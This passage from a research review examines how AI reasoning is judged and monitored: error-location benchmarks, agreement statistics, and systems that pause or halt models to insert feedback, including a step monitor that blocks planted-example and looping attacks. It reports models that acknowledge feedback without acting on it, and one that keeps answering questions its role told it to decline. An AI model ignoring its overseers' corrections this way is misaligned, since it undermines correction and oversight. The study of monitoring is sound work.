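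Planted faults are also somewhat artificial. A real mistake usually carries through to later steps, but Mittal and Arike left the later steps unchanged. A judge reading the whole solution could therefore notice that step 8 clashes with step 9. An ordinary error may not provide this clue, and a judge reading the solution as it is produced would not have seen step 9 yet.

They also removed steps to see whether judges would notice the gaps. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the judges still gave the reasoning an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1 with access to the missing steps, so this part of the test compares models' scores with another set of model scores. The result is still a concern for anyone who judges reasoning from a summary, because a summary also leaves out most of the steps.

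Models have become much better at locating errors. The 2024 benchmark BIG-Bench Mistake tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in reasoning on five mechanical tasks. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested several newer models on it and compared them with GPT-4.

| Task | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
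| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1% | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 50.7% | 64.3% |

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the other two are OpenAI models from 2025. All three are now old, since OpenAI has released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors is therefore out of date if it rests on GPT-4. o3's remaining errors on word sorting also do not establish a limit on what models can do.

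Training a model to reason at length accounts for some of the improvement, but the benefit varies by task. Von Recum and colleagues tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason before answering and one not. In word sorting, the reasoning version located 50.8% of errors, compared with 2.8% for the other version. In arithmetic, they located 76.4% and 76.0% respectively.

### How far people agree with each other

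All these scores are based on the assumption that human labels are correct. To check how reliable the labels are, researchers have several people judge the same steps and count how often they agree. But raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who approve nearly every step will agree nearly all the time even if neither reads the work.

Cohen's kappa, for two judges, corrects for this:

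κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of steps on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each called steps faulty at their usual rate but chose the steps at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more judges, using the average agreement between pairs and a single rate pooled across all judges.

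Suppose Ann and Ben each judge two sets of 1,000 steps, one where faults are rare and one where half the steps are faulty.

| | Faults are rare | Half the steps are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 968 | 485 |
| Only Ann says faulty | 15 | 15 |
| Only Ben says faulty | 15 | 15 |
| Both say faulty | 2 | 485 |
| Raw agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 96.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.10 | 0.94 |

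In the first set, each of them calls 17 steps faulty and 983 sound. If they gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on 96.7% of the steps (0.983 × 0.983 + 0.017 × 0.017). They actually agree on barely more than that, so kappa is close to zero.

The low kappa in the first set is informative, although researchers often describe a low kappa of this kind as an artefact of the lopsided labels. Ann and Ben disagree about no more steps in the first set than in the second, but of the 32 steps that at least one of them called faulty in the first set, they agreed about only two. Anyone who relies on them to find faults should care more about those 32 steps than about the 968 that both approved.

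In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students checked whether each answer contained the four steps of the court's test, which ask whether there was an interference, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary. The students disagreed on only 11 of 240 steps, and pairs of students agreed 97% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.14 because the students gave almost all the steps the same label.

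Raina and colleagues attribute the low kappa to almost every step being present. Their kappa of 0.14 with 11 splits is also possible only if 13 of the 720 individual verdicts were "absent" and the three students never all agreed that a step was missing. The study therefore shows that the students agree on when a step is present, but it provides no evidence that they can agree on when one is absent.

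*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled what scientific agents were doing at each point, such as stating a hypothesis, running a test or interpreting evidence, and how these points were connected. Three experts then reviewed the labels on 25 records of agents' work. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.067. One pair agreed on 98.8% of the labels for single points but had a kappa of −0.006.

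The paper therefore prefers an adjusted measure called PABAK, which came to 0.853. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. Ann and Ben would score 0.94 in both sets, so PABAK doesn't show whether judges agree on the rare faulty cases.

Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the experts agreed with the model more often (95.7%) than with each other, and they take this as a sign that the model's labels are as good as an expert's. But the experts were reviewing labels the model had already supplied, so they counted as agreeing with it whenever they let a label stand. One expert rejected 7.2% of the labels for single points and another rejected 0.7%. The two disagreed on 7.9%, as they would if they never rejected the same label. When two people each accept most of the model's labels and reject different ones, they will each agree with the model more often than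 with each other.

Kappa is much higher in a study where the verdicts are more balanced. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B checked solutions against a list of criteria written for each problem, such as "expands the product correctly". Two of the authors judged the same 664 items. They agreed with the model on 89.3% of them, which is lower than in the other two studies, yet kappa was 0.76. Agreement expected by chance was therefore about 55%, as it would be if roughly two-thirds of the verdicts went one way. Locating the step was again harder than reaching a verdict, since people and model agreed only 80.7% of the time on which step an item referred to.

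These conditions are better than a live judge usually has. Somebody had already written out what to look for in each problem, and the people had developed the method that relied on the judge. The result supports using a language model to apply specific criteria to mathematics, but it isn't evidence that the same model would find an unexpected fault.

Agreement is worse when judges grade the quality of a step. In the legal study, the students also rated each step's thoroughness from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that can handle graded scales, was only 0.09 among the students and 0.41 among three language models that did the same task (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). The models' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

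Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The evidence that they aren't a valid substitute is thin, because the students agreed so little that their average is mostly noise. If we treat alpha as an ordinary measure of reliability, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with an average of three such students, so 0.33 is respectable. The data don't show whether the models agree with each other because they share a bias or because all three detect real differences that the students scored inconsistently.

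All three students and all three models ranked the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. Averages over many cases can be reliable enough for comparing prompts even when single verdicts are not, but someone who interrupts a model halfway through a problem is acting on a single verdict.

### Reasoning that these tests leave out

A test built on human labels can include only reasoning that people can label. ProcessBench's experts needed reference solutions even for problems that already had published answers, and the 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded presumably included many of the hardest to judge. A judge's score on the rest may poorly predict its accuracy on a new proof that no annotator can follow. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation becomes more costly as reasoning gets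 longer, and that people may need a model's help to find errors in tasks near or beyond expert level. Labels made with that help would no longer be an independent check on models.

A tester who plants a fault in a solution knows where it is without having to find it. But the tester still has to start from a solution that somebody trusts to be correct, and the fault can only be as subtle as the person or model writing it can make it.

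The solutions in these tests also come from models that were not trained to satisfy the judge. Training a model on a judge's verdicts can change the solutions it produces. When Xie and colleagues trained a model with an earlier method that gives one overall score for meeting the criteria, the model learned to show signs of care. In 48.1% of its attempts at a set of competition problems, it repeatedly rewrote and rechecked its steps, often without reaching an answer.

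Unusually, Xie and colleagues checked their judge on work from a model in training. The 664 items came from ten stages of training with that same judge. But they give only one agreement figure for all ten stages combined, so readers can't tell from it whether the judge became easier to fool as training went on.

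## Experiments that pause a model and insert feedback

In 2023, Paul and colleagues used REFINER to test finding and repairing faulty reasoning steps together. One model, the generator, turns a word problem into an equation. A second model, the critic, comments on the equation, and the generator writes a new one. The critic comments only once the equation is complete, so REFINER doesn't interrupt the reasoning partway, but the feedback arrives before the final answer.

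To train the critic, Paul and colleagues automatically introduced errors into correct equations by changing a number, swapping an operator or leaving one out. They knew what was wrong with each equation, so they could attach the right comment without human labels. The comments follow templates. For example, "the operator in #0 is incorrect" gives the location of the error but not the correction.

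The generator had 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. These are its results on SVAMP, a set of school-level word problems:

| Setup | Correct equations |
|---|---|
| No critic at any stage | 34.1% |
| Critic during training only | 39.8% |
| Critic during training and use | 47.2% |
| Perfect critic during training and use | 66.0% |

Training with feedback added 5.7 points even without the critic, and live comments added another 7.4. The last row probably overstates the gain from better comments alone, because the perfect critic could comment three times and the ordinary one only once.

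When Paul and colleagues replaced a quarter of the perfect critic's comments with random ones, the generator did worse than it did with the ordinary critic. This generator had trained with a perfect critic, so it had not learned to disregard bad comments. Generators that trained with mostly random comments (over 75%) learned to ignore the critic, and then did no better with a perfect critic than with an ordinary one.

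The ordinary critic gave exactly the right comment only about 70% of the time, but it still helped. Its mistakes were probably milder than random comments, since some were incomplete or partly right.

The critic also helped GPT-3.5, which is about 800 times the critic's size and was not trained to use its feedback. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SVAMP rose from 67.1% to 70.6% with the critic, but only to 67.6% with its own feedback. On an artificial logic task, the critic raised GPT-3.5's share of correct steps from 14.3% to 21.1%, but its share of correct conclusions rose only from 40.6% to 42.1%. Correcting the steps made little difference to the conclusions because GPT-3.5 was already reaching many correct conclusions without correct steps.

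### Pausing at "wait"

Think-with-Me (Wang et al., January 2026) interrupts a reasoning model during its reasoning, which often runs to thousands of tokens before the model answers. Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent "overthinking", where a model keeps checking an answer it already has, and "overshoot", where it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

Researchers looked for good places to pause in a model's solutions to 200 competition mathematics problems. Words such as "wait" and "but" usually began a new check or a new approach. Continuing past such a word was associated with higher final accuracy if the model had not yet found the answer, and with lower accuracy if it had.

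The resulting procedure has five steps:

1. The model reasons until it writes one of these transitional words.
2. A judge, either a person or an LLM proxy, reads the problem and the reasoning so far. The judge decides whether the reasoning is valid ("rationality") and whether it has reached an answer ("completeness").
3. The two decisions give four possible verdicts. If the reasoning is valid and complete, the feedback tells the model to stop and answer. If it is valid but incomplete, the feedback tells the model to carry on. If it is invalid, with or without an answer, the judge adds a suggestion for improving it.
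4. The system inserts the feedback between special tags, which separate it from the model's own reasoning, and the model resumes.
5. The cycle repeats until the model ends its reasoning. After ten rounds, the system forces it to answer.

If a model finished the faulty shirt solution and then wrote "wait", the right verdict would be "invalid but complete", with a suggestion to check the discount.

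Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to work in this way. The model made eight attempts at each training problem with live feedback from the proxy, and the training favoured attempts that scored above the group's average. An attempt earned one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. It also gained or lost up to half a point for length, with the shortest attempt scoring best, but a wrong answer could not earn a length bonus. The reward does not require the model to follow the feedback, so in principle the model can learn to disregard comments that lead it to wrong answers.

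### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time and tested each version on AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The model attempted each problem 32 times, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Version | Accuracy on AIME24 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 73.85% |
| Training by imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 63.33% |
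| Feedback without tags | 57.91% |
| Judge reports only "complete" or "incomplete" | 44.06% |
| Pause every 256 tokens | 38.33% |
| No training to use feedback | 33.75% |
| Original model, no feedback | 40.00% |

Without training in how to use feedback, the model did worse when it received comments partway through a solution than when it received none. Accuracy also fell on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 84.05% to 75.23%.

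The yes/no version removes both the judge's assessment of whether the reasoning is valid and its suggestions, so the 30-point drop could come from either loss. The judge now gives roughly a signal to stop or carry on. That did no better than training the same model to be brief and giving it no feedback, which scored 45.71%.

Paul and colleagues tested their trained generator without its critic, but Wang and colleagues report no such test of their trained model. This comparison is important because the model might have kept much of its improvement without a judge. The closest substitute is the model they trained for brevity, but it was never trained on interrupted solutions, and its reward contained only the length term.

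They also compared their system with Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its work after finishing it. Both used the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the proxy judge, so feedback during reasoning can be compared with feedback afterwards.

| Setup | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 84.05% | 22.25% | 22.29% |
| Untrained model, feedback after the answer | 87.00% | 25.00% | 29.63% |
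| Untrained model, feedback during reasoning | 75.23% | 37.24% | 28.00% |
| Trained model, feedback during reasoning | 90.60% | 65.22% | 34.86% |

Wang and colleagues compare the second row with the fourth and conclude that feedback after the answer suits reasoning models poorly. But only the model in the fourth row was trained to use feedback. In the two middle rows, where neither model was, feedback during reasoning scored 12 points lower than feedback after the answer on MATH500, higher on GPQA and about the same on programming. On the programming problems, the model without this training wrote about 1,500 tokens with feedback during reasoning and about 7,300 with feedback afterwards. These figures show more clearly that interrupting a model saves tokens than that it improves answers.

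The training result may also be fragile. Halving the weight of any one of the three rewards left AIME24 accuracy between 42% and 46%. Those percentages are consistent with 90 attempts rather than the 960 used for the 73.85% result, but the full system got 65.56% when Wang and colleagues tested it on 90. A method that loses about 20 points when one weight changes might also do much worse on a second training run, and Wang and colleagues describe training with only one random seed.

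### Five students and a language model

Wang and colleagues also had five graduate students in computer science act as judges, using the same criteria as the proxy. The students pressed a button to give one of the verdicts and could add a suggestion. Each kind of judge guided the trained model through 90 attempts per test, or three attempts at each of the 30 problems in each of the two AIME competitions.

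| Test | Students | Qwen2.5-72B | Gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.56% | 94.44% | +1.1 | ±6.4 |
| MATH500 | 90.00% | 92.23% | −2.2 | ±8.3 |
| AIME24 | 61.62% | 65.56% | −3.9 | ±14.0 |
| AIME25 | 61.11% | 55.56% | +5.6 | ±14.4 |
| GPQA | 64.44% | 66.67% | −2.2 | ±13.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.44% | 36.67% | −2.2 | ±14.0 |

The margins do not come from Wang and colleagues. They follow from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

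margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/90 + p₂(1 − p₂)/90 )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies as fractions. On AIME25, the students' measured advantage of 5.6 points is compatible with a true difference anywhere from a 20-point advantage to a 9-point disadvantage. Every gap in the table is much smaller than its margin of error.

The formula treats the two sets of attempts as unrelated. If both judges worked on the same problems, a paired comparison could be more precise, but even the largest gap would not be statistically significant. That gap was on AIME25, where the students' total was five attempts higher (55 against 50). In the best case for the students, the results would differ on only those five attempts, all in their favour. If each difference were equally likely to favour either judge, all five would favour the same one 1 time in 16, which is more often than the conventional threshold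 of 1 in 20.

Across all six tests, the model was right about 68% of the time with either judge, with a margin of error of about six points. This rules out a very large average difference between the students and the proxy under these conditions, but it doesn't show that they are equally good. Wang and colleagues would have needed about 2,400 attempts with each judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point gap on a test like AIME24.

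The conditions also favoured the proxy somewhat, because the model had learned to respond to the proxy's feedback. Feedback from people who wrote in a different style would have been less familiar to it.

The students' feedback was much shorter than the proxy's, averaging about 11 tokens per pause on AIME24 compared with about 100. It made up 2% to 4% of the text in a solution, compared with 14% to 25% for the proxy's. The two took about the same time on easy problems, just under three seconds in total for a GSM8K problem, but on AIME25 the students spent 60 seconds per problem and the proxy spent 22.

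The students spent about sixty seconds judging the reasoning on each AIME25 problem. They judged it about six times, so each verdict took around ten seconds. Even if they also read while the model was writing, they had less than two minutes for 2,000 tokens or more of competition mathematics, so they were probably skimming. The experiment therefore compares the proxy with people making quick judgements, and people who had time to check each line might have done better.

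### Agreement and accuracy

On 90 MATH500 problems, Wang and colleagues tried three language models as the proxy and used kappa to measure how well each agreed with a human evaluator at the same pauses.

| Proxy | Kappa with the human | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.45 | 63.33% | 29.14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.51 | 73.85% | 34.86% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.68 | 76.56% | 40.57% |

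The proxies that agreed more with the human also produced better results, and Wang and colleagues treat kappa as a measure of feedback quality. With only three proxies, though, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. On AIME24, the smaller increase in kappa, from 0.45 to 0.51, came with the larger gain, over ten points, while the increase from 0.51 to 0.68 came with a gain of less than three.

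The more capable models may be better in general, including at judging as people do and giving useful advice. To test whether agreement itself matters, researchers would need to compare proxies of similar ability that agree with people to different degrees. They would also need to know how well two people agree at these pauses, since that limits how well any proxy can agree with people.

### Hints in the feedback

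Wang and colleagues told the proxy to evaluate the reasoning and not to provide the final answer. One of their examples shows that feedback on the reasoning can come close to giving the answer. The problem was to find 1 raised to the power 2^235423523. The model wrote that the exponent was astronomically large and then "But", at which point the system paused it. The proxy called this incorrect reasoning and told the model to use the fact that 1ⁿ = 1 for any real number n.

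That comment solves the problem. It also rejects reasoning that was unproductive but not false, so by some standards it is a false alarm. The example combines judgement of the first solver with help from a second, and any benefit could come from either.

On AIME24, at least, the proxy can't have simply been giving the model the answers. The proxy, Qwen2.5-72B, solved only 16.67% of the problems alone, while the model it was judging solved 40% without feedback. The proxy could still have supplied useful facts or noticed a bad approach to problems it couldn't finish itself.

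The students' results suggest that long hints weren't essential. Comments of about 11 tokens can contain little mathematics, yet the model scored 61.62% on AIME24 with them, compared with 44.06% with yes/no feedback. A verdict on whether the reasoning is valid may improve the score more than the suggestions do. Wang and colleagues could have tested this directly by having the proxy give the four verdicts without suggestions.

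Another of Wang and colleagues' examples doesn't support their explanation. An archery class has between 30 and 50 students, and the teachers can't divide it into equal groups, with or without themselves included. The answer is 41, because 41 and 43, the total with the teachers, are both prime. Think-with-Me got this right after a single comment that its reasoning was sound but unfinished. The original model answered 35, which Wang and colleagues present as overshoot. But in the solution they print, the original model never proposed 41. It briefly considered that the number might be prime, rejected the idea and then searched among the wrong numbers. Think-with-Me had already settled on a prime number before the judge commented, so the comment can't explain that choice.

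Overshoot may be uncommon. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that two other small reasoning models proposed a correct answer and later changed it in less than 3% of their solutions. If the rate is similar for the model in Think-with-Me, stopping it before it changes a correct answer could explain only a small part of a 34-point improvement on AIME24.

### Figures that disagree

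Several of the numbers in the Think-with-Me paper conflict with each other:

- The full system scores 65.22% on GPQA in the main results and 29.90% in the comparison of pausing schedules. The average length is 1,136.38 tokens in both places, which suggests that the same solutions received two different scores.
- On AIME24 the accuracy stays at 73.85%, but the average length is 1,182.50 tokens in some tables and 1,998.20 in others.
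- The abstract reports 81% less text than QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, on AIME24. The main results give 71%, and the longer of the two average lengths would give 51%.
- The students' score of 61.62% on AIME24 is impossible with 90 attempts. Fifty-five correct answers would be 61.11% and 56 would be 62.22%.

The last of these makes no difference, because the gap between the judges is well within the margin of error either way. The GPQA figures matter much more. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the original model scored 22.25% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 10.61%. Models that score worse than guessing have probably left many answers unfinished or in a form the scoring program could not read. Some of the improvement on GPQA may therefore come from finishing answers properly within the 8,000-token limit.

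The improvement on AIME24 is better supported. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the original model reached 50.00% and Think-with-Me 75.94%, so running out of tokens explains only part of the difference. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the judge and how much from the training.

### Choosing when to look

Wang and colleagues compared four schedules for pausing:

| Pause | AIME24 | MATH500 |
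|---|---|---|
| At transitional words | 73.85% | 90.60% |
| At blank lines | 56.35% | 86.60% |
| After every sentence | 51.11% | 82.40% |
| Every 256 tokens | 38.33% | 80.00% |

They argue that the other schedules interrupt the model mid-thought, so the judge assesses a fragment. This fits the finding that stopping every 256 tokens, which can cut a sentence in two, did worse than stopping after every sentence. But if the model trained only with pauses at transitional words, that schedule also matched its training more closely. The other schedules allowed up to 1,000 interruptions instead of ten, so the amount of feedback differed as well.

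A weakness of pausing at transitional words is that the judge sees the work only when the model hesitates. On GSM8K, the system paused less than once per problem on average. The shirt solution contains no "wait", so the model would have finished it without any check. Pausing at these words is better suited to cutting short needless doubt than to catching confident mistakes.

The timing of feedback within a solution also matters. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed the task while models were working on it and found that performance dropped by up to 60% when the change came late. One cause, which they call "self-doubt", is that a model does worse as it tries to take in the new information. Their updates changed the problem itself, so a comment on a mistake may be easier to use. But a late correction also requires the model to revise a long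 stretch of text that depends on the error.

### Checking without stopping

A judge that reads alongside the model can check its reasoning often without slowing it down. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) does this with checks written as code. When a simple marker appears in the reasoning, such as a blank line or "but wait", the system copies the reasoning so far and prompts the model to continue the copy by stating the facts that a check needs, such as the moves made in a maze, while the original reasoning continues uninterrupted.

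Each check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", where "unknown" means the reasoning doesn't yet contain enough to decide. If no check returns "false", the model's reasoning continues unaffected. Otherwise, the system discards everything the model has written since the copy was made, inserts the feedback and lets the model continue from there. It can present the feedback as the output of a tool or as the model's own self-correction, beginning with "Wait". After five failed corrections, the system gives no solution.

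Because the system discards the later text, the model doesn't have to correct conclusions it drew from the error. The system can't undo actions that change something in the outside world, such as an update to a customer's account, so it holds those until the check has finished.

On a test of telephone-company customer service, Qwen3-30B completed 87% of tasks with this system and 32% without it. The feedback comes from code rather than the judgment of a person or language model, though a language model wrote the code from the company's policy document. The method needs rules that code can express. A program can check whether an agent verified a customer's plan before changing it, but not whether the agent put customers first, unless somebody defines that precisely. A check can also fail if the copy reports the facts wrongly.

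*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from Think-with-Me, uses a language model to check every step in parallel. This monitor reads the problem and all the steps so far, and halts the model at the first fault. Its prompt lists six kinds of fault: misreading the problem, committing a logical fallacy, miscalculating, looping, drifting from the goal, and jumping to a conclusion without reasoning. It also excludes tentative remarks such as "maybe X is true", which are a normal part of exploring a problem.

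With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the monitor found the first fault in 92% of 600 faulty solutions. Logical fallacies were the hardest to find, at 77%, because each line of a fallacy can look reasonable. The breakdown by kind of fault is a little uncertain because the percentages fit 100 solutions per kind, but the paper describes taking 100 from each of six sources. The monitor wrongly halted 2.07% of sound solutions from ProcessBench and 5.75% from BIG-Bench Mistake. These rates are for whole solutions, so they are far better than the false-alarm rates of 10% to 30% per step that Mittal and Arike found in models from 2025.

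The list of faults made a large difference for two of the models. Without it, Gemini-3-Flash found only 59.33% of the first faults, and GPT-5.5 fell from 89.67% to 73.00%. The open model Qwen3.5-35B barely changed, from 90.33% to 88.83%. How well a proxy judges therefore depends partly on its prompt.

Halting a model prevents harm but does not correct its errors. With the monitor running, GPT-4o scored the same on GSM8K as before (91.60%), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about two points on GSM8K and lost almost three on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The monitor did much better against deliberate attacks. One attack plants doctored worked examples in the prompt to lead the model to a wrong answer, and its success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 89% to 0.5%. That rate counts wrong final answers, so stopping the model lowers it even if the user never gets a right answer. Another attack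 traps a model in an endless loop, where halting is what the user needs. Against this attack, the monitor cut one model's average output from about 8,200 tokens to 52.

### Letting the model signal the moment

Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu trained a model to show an overseer when to look. Whenever its current best answer changes, the model writes an "answer" signal, the new answer, and then a "continue" or "stop" signal. The overseer can change "continue" to "stop" or "stop" to "continue".

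To make the training examples, they cut off a model's reasoning after each step and made it answer immediately. They then inserted these provisional answers into the text at the points where they changed, and trained the model on the result. The signals did not reduce performance. One of the two models they trained, Qwen3-8B, went from 62.5% to 69.2% on the 2025 AIME problems. When they replaced the signals on these problems, it always stopped when told to stop, but continued only 31% of the time when told to continue.

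Cui and colleagues then trained a small overseer, which could not reason at length itself, to stop the model once it had the right answer or was getting nowhere. The overseer learned when it decided only at the "answer" signals, but its training broke down when it had to decide after every step, probably because most steps didn't change the answer and so gave it little to learn from. It was better at stopping hopeless attempts when it saw only the sequence of provisional answers and the number of lines between them, and could then cut up to half of the wasted tokens. When it saw the full text, it mostly learned to predict when the model was about to stop anyway.

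An overseer who looks only at provisional answers is not judging the reasoning steps. This is closer to outcome supervision applied early, and such an overseer would also approve the shirt solution.

For safety, however, an overseer may need to see a provisional answer. Cui and colleagues tested this in Hazardworld, a grid where an agent collects objects and must avoid certain tiles, such as water. A language model trained to label the proposed moves as safe or unsafe was unreliable throughout training, with an F1 score that varied between 12% and 66%. A simple program with rules drawn from the outcomes of earlier games scored 99.54%.

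They therefore had the program step in whenever the model's reasoning ended in an unsafe move, substituting the last safe move the model had considered, or no move if there was none. The program found a safe alternative in over 80% of these cases, and the agent's success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

Much of that rise probably didn't depend on looking at the reasoning. An agent fails in Hazardworld if it breaks the safety rule too often, so a nearly perfect filter on its final moves would prevent most failures. The signals give the agent something useful to do instead of standing still, but Cui and colleagues don't report how it would have done with the filter alone, so we don't know how much the signals helped. The safer agent also scored lower on average, with 3.99 instead of 4.64 before any penalty for breaking the rule too often.

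## Whether a model acts on the feedback it is given

Accurate feedback helps only if the model acts on it, so a supervisor needs to know how the model responds to a comment as well as whether the comment is right. In the Think-with-Me experiments, a model without special training did worse at competition mathematics when it received comments partway through its reasoning.

### Three things to measure

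Suppose a judge reads the faulty shirt solution and comments, "Check the discount." The model can acknowledge the comment, change the faulty step, and change what follows from that step. It can do some of these without the others:

| What the model writes next | Acknowledges the comment | Changes the step | Changes what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 40 is 8, leaving 32. 10% of 32 is 1. 32 + 1 = 33. | No | No | No |
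| Good point, I'll check. 25% of 40 is 8, leaving 32. 10% of 32 is 1. 32 + 1 = 33. | Yes | No | No |
| 25% of 40 is 10, leaving 30. 10% of 32 is 1. 32 + 1 = 33. | No | Yes | No |
| 25% of 40 is 10, leaving 30. 10% of 30 is 3. 30 + 3 = 33. | No | Yes | Yes |

All four versions end in $33, so the final answer reveals nothing about uptake here.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model acknowledged feedback without acting on it. A programming task did not name a function that its tests would call, and the error message supplied the name. Qwen3 Coder Flash, a model from Alibaba, resubmitted the same code twice. On its fourth attempt it explained the mismatch as "a copy-paste error in the main problem header" but kept the old name. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 received the same kind of message, renamed its function and passed on the second attempt.

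### Feedback Friction

When a model fails after receiving feedback, the feedback may have been bad, or the model may have used it badly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Feedback Friction*. In their experiment, a "solver" model attempts a problem. If its answer is wrong, a feedback model receives the attempt, the correct answer and, where the dataset includes one, a full worked solution, and writes feedback. The solver then tries again with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. This continues for up to ten rounds.

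The experiment had three grades of feedback:

- The bare statement that the answer is wrong.
- The solver's own analysis of its mistake, written with the correct answer in view.
- An analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, again with the correct answer in view.

The prompt for both kinds of analysis asked for the wrong step and a way to reach the correct answer, without revealing that answer. A filter also masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback, but it didn't mask intermediate steps, so good feedback could guide the solver through almost the whole solution.

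Jiang and colleagues tested three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They compared each model with a ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal solver that makes full use of the feedback. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the ceiling on AIME, or about five to seven of its 30 problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

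Better feedback did help. With GPT-4.1 mini's analysis, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points more than when it was told only that it was wrong. The GPQA score without the analysis is strange, because each question has only four options and a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would need at most four attempts. Maverick still failed about 14% of the questions after ten rounds of being told it was wrong. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues found that models kept returning to one or two options they had already tried.

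The researchers had o4-mini sort the two Claude solvers' remaining failures on four of the tests by cause. Depending on the test and the solver, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance" and most of the rest to poor feedback. The share attributed to feedback resistance was 100% for both solvers on AIME, but this covers only a few problems. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

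"Resistance" covers any failure to use sound feedback, whether the solver ignores the advice or tries to follow it and can't. Inability probably explains much of the result on an artificial multiplication task with altered rules, where no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds. A solver that ignores advice may need a clearer instruction, while one that can't carry it out needs to be given a smaller step or replaced with a stronger model.

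Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations and found no support for any of them:

- Overconfidence: the probability that a solver gave to the words of its first answer did not predict how much it improved.
- Familiarity: solvers were no more stubborn about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- Complexity: the number of steps a problem required made little difference.
- Unusually hard questions: different models got stuck on different ones.

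Some of these measures are rough. A model can assign high probability to its words and still be unsure of its conclusion, so overconfidence in the ordinary sense remains possible. Familiarity was tested on only one model.

Jiang and colleagues also tried making the solver's output more random in each round, which barely helped. The solver did better when they also generated 25 answers and discarded any it had already given, but it still fell short of the ceiling.

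### Newer models and clearer requests

The solvers in Feedback Friction date from 2024 and 2025. Yen and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Seq@K is the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts, with feedback after each failure.

The results varied greatly by task. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions, the feedback listed which requirements the model had met. With this feedback, seven models solved 93% to 100% of the tasks within five attempts, compared with 50% to 83% in five independent attempts. On DKR, which tests reasoning with specialist knowledge, models solved only 27% to 50% within five attempts, even with the best feedback setting for each model. Yen and colleagues did not separate poor feedback from poor use of it, so the DKR shortfall isn't directly comparable to the one in Feedback Friction.

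Claude Opus 5.5 compared 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them and classified 44% as addressing all the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. A second Claude model assigned the same category to 80% of a sample (kappa 0.73). No person labelled the revisions, and Claude models produced some of the work under review.

In one of the unhelpful cases, GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs who had to decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. After feedback that it should have declined, it still answered the question in every revision and changed only the painting job it recommended.

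Revisions that addressed all the feedback could still fail because the model broke a requirement it had met before. This was most common on AdvancedIF and DKR, where an answer has to meet many requirements at once. A supervisor who checks only the line they commented on would miss the new error.

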